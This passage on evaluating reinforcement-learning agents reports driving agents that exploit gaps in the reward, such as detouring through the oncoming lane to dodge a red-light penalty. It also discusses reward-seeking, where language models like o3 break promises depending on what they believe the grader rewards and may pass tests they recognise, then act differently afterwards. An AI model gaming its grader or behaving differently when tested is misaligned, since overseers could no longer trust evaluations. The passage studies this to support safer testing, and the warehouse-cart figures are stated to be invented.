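Trained agents can break rules that their training simulator didn't enforce. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 cases in which CARLA recorded their Transformer driver running a red light. In about 84%, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction, but the training simulator penalised only touching the line while the light was red. In the other 16%, the car took the detour through the oncoming lane described earlier.

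During the test, every reward weight was at its maximum, including the red-light penalty. A higher penalty makes this detour around the line more attractive, because only crossing the line is penalized. The training simulator's count of red-light penalties therefore could not have revealed the problem. CARLA revealed it because its rule doesn't depend on the same line. So an operator needs a second definition of each important event, written separately from the reward.

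Once the operator has a list of violations, watching a few of the episodes is often enough to discover such a habit. If 16% of violations involve the same trick, a random sample of 20 violations has a 97% chance of including at least one example of it.

Other driving rules had no reward term, so the reward weights gave no basis for predicting how drivers would treat them. Sisask and colleagues built 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one approaching from a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines, only one encounter turned out differently. The drivers decided who went first without using the road markings. This works when the other car runs the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait.

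The driver was similarly inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%.

A reference policy learned from people can fill some of these gaps. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for actions that are likely under a model of human driving, and a penalty for departing from that model. Compared with plain self-play, this cut the average distance between the closest simulated path and the recorded human one from 12.7 metres to 4.1, and raised a realism score from 0.710 to 0.741. When the reward makes several actions equally good, the operator can then expect the agents to act much as people do, although the model will also copy common human mistakes.

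### Strategies that pay in every environment

Training in many environments may also change what an agent learns to aim for. *Reward-seeking* means acting on a belief about what the grader (the program or model that scores the agent) will reward. The Tartu drivers' detour is different, because a car can learn that going round a line earns reward without having any idea that something is scoring it.

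A reward-seeking model acts exactly like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Its behaviour becomes hard to predict when the grader rewards something else, or when nothing is grading it.

A calculation shows why variety might encourage reward-seeking. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, divided equally among several environments. Each update increases the weight of every strategy that earns reward in that environment by 1%. Each environment has a local strategy that earns reward only there. Reward-seeking earns reward in all of them but starts out 1,000 times less common than the local strategies.

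| Environments | Updates for each local strategy | Result in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Local strategy 1,000 times more common |
| 2 | 500 | Local strategy 7 times more common |
| 10 | 100 | Reward-seeking 8 times more common |
| 100 | 10 | Reward-seeking 19 times more common |

By the same arithmetic, any strategy that works in every environment, including careful driving, has an advantage. If every update also improves the skill the designer wants, that skill keeps its initial lead over reward-seeking. The risk is therefore greatest when each environment needs a different skill and the only thing the environments share is that the agent is scored.

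The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be before it becomes dominant. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it across different training pipelines and models. Testing whether variety itself favours reward-seeking would require comparing narrow and varied training at equal compute.

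The best measurements so far come from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

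An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of what it had learned about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more often on average, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

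This experiment measured changes over the course of training and didn't test whether more varied training caused them, so a longer run on a narrow set of tasks might have had the same effect. The result may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a LessWrong post, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every training run produces reward-seekers.

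None of these measurements comes from agents trained together. A small driving network receives positions, speeds and its own reward weights, and probably has no internal representation of a grader. Reward conditioning does make the network's behavior depend on a description of its reward, but the operator supplies that description and can keep it fixed.

The concern applies more directly to language models that learn to negotiate or play many games. They may already know how such training works, and the scoring is one of the few things all the games share. An operator could adapt Højmark and colleagues' test by teaching one copy of a bargaining model that its grader rewards the largest share, and another that its grader rewards a fair split. If the two copies make very different offers, the model's fairness depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Stating in the prompt what the grader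 rewards is a weaker test, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested.

Adding more environments may not fix the problem once it appears. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full reward in the new environments too, so the reward signal doesn't push it to change.

### An acceptance procedure

An operator can check all of these predictions before deployment. Suppose a company has trained carts to carry goods around a warehouse. In each training episode, it drew a collision weight between 0 and 4 and a harsh-braking weight between 0 and 0.5 for each cart. The company plans to deploy the carts with weights of 3 and 0.2. Before testing, it decides that at least 98% of journeys must finish on time and no more than 1% may include a collision. The results below are invented to show the method.

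The company saves the network with its weights frozen and decides whether carts will pick their most probable action or choose at random according to the policy, since the two can produce different behavior. It also fixes every input that sets the network's objective or role. When Marvi and colleagues switched their finished network from its normal role to the probing one, the same car began to seek out risky encounters and collided in scenes it had previously handled safely.

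The company then simulates 2,000 separate journeys and follows one cart in each, because carts in the same simulation can share a collision. It records 10 journeys with a collision, a rate of 0.5%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 0.85%, so the network passes.

Next, the company changes one weight at a time for the whole fleet and runs 2,000 journeys at each setting. It also tries one combination of changes, because changing two weights together can have a different effect from changing each one alone.

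| Collision weight | Braking weight | On time | Journeys with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 98.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 98.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 96.1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 98.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 96.3% | 0.8% |

Raising the collision weight to 4 makes the carts late without preventing any more collisions. Changing the braking weight is more dangerous. If someone doubles it because customers complain about damaged goods, collisions rise to 1.3%, because the carts learn to avoid braking hard. The difference between 0.5% and 0.8% could be chance, but the one between 0.5% and 1.3% is nearly three standard errors.

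At each setting, the company also counts events with code that doesn't use the reward function, and watches some of the episodes. If the carts lose reward for crossing a painted line at a junction, the separate count should include every cart that enters out of turn, whether or not it crosses the line. If training varied physical properties that the carts couldn't observe, such as how strongly they respond to steering commands, the company should test a range of values for those too.

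Five training runs with different seeds have collision rates of 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 2.1% at the deployed weights. The average of 0.82% meets the limit, but one network clearly fails. The company can deploy one of the good networks after measuring it again on new journeys, but it can't assume that the next network trained in the same way will be as good. Even if all five had passed, the true share of bad networks could be as high as 45% at the same level of confidence, so every retrained network needs its own test.

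**Testing with unfamiliar agents and an unvaried baseline.** The company trains a second network of the same design, with the same compute and tuning, using only the deployed weights. It then tests both networks on the same journeys in four kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of journeys with a collision.

| Other vehicles | Varied weights | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same network | 0.5% | 0.3% |
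| Networks from other seeds | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Carts following simple rules | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Forklifts repeating recorded human driving | 1.6% | 3.8% |

The network with varied weights collides slightly more often among its own copies. It does better in all other traffic, but it still exceeds the 1% limit near forklifts. The company can accept it for aisles that only carts use. For the other aisles, the company could add forklift recordings to training, as long as it keeps different recordings for the next test.

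Testing needs several kinds of traffic because one kind can hide a difference between networks. In Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026), letting the driving policy control some of the surrounding cars during training made little difference on the nuPlan benchmark. The developers think this is because nuPlan's own traffic follows simple rules and doesn't reward more natural interaction, and they still use this training for real-world deployment. If other vehicles might try to take advantage of the carts, the company should also train a new opponent against the frozen network and measure how much the opponent gains.

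If the agents are language models, the tests should look as much like deployment as possible, with the same instructions, tools and record-keeping. A reward-seeking model that recognises a test may pass it and act differently afterwards.

A record of the training schedule helps predict what agents will do, because the final reward weights don't fully determine their behavior. As in the stag hunt, two groups with the same final rewards can act in opposite ways if only one of them shared rewards earlier in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained single agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments to learn how training history affects the goals they pursue there.

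The company should therefore keep the range and distribution of every weight, the dates of all changes, the environments and opponents used at each stage, the seeds, the code and regular copies of the network. It should also list every temporary reward, including potential-based shaping, which can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. The company can then trace a strange habit to the stage where it first appeared, retrain from the last copy that doesn't have it, and repeat the same tests.
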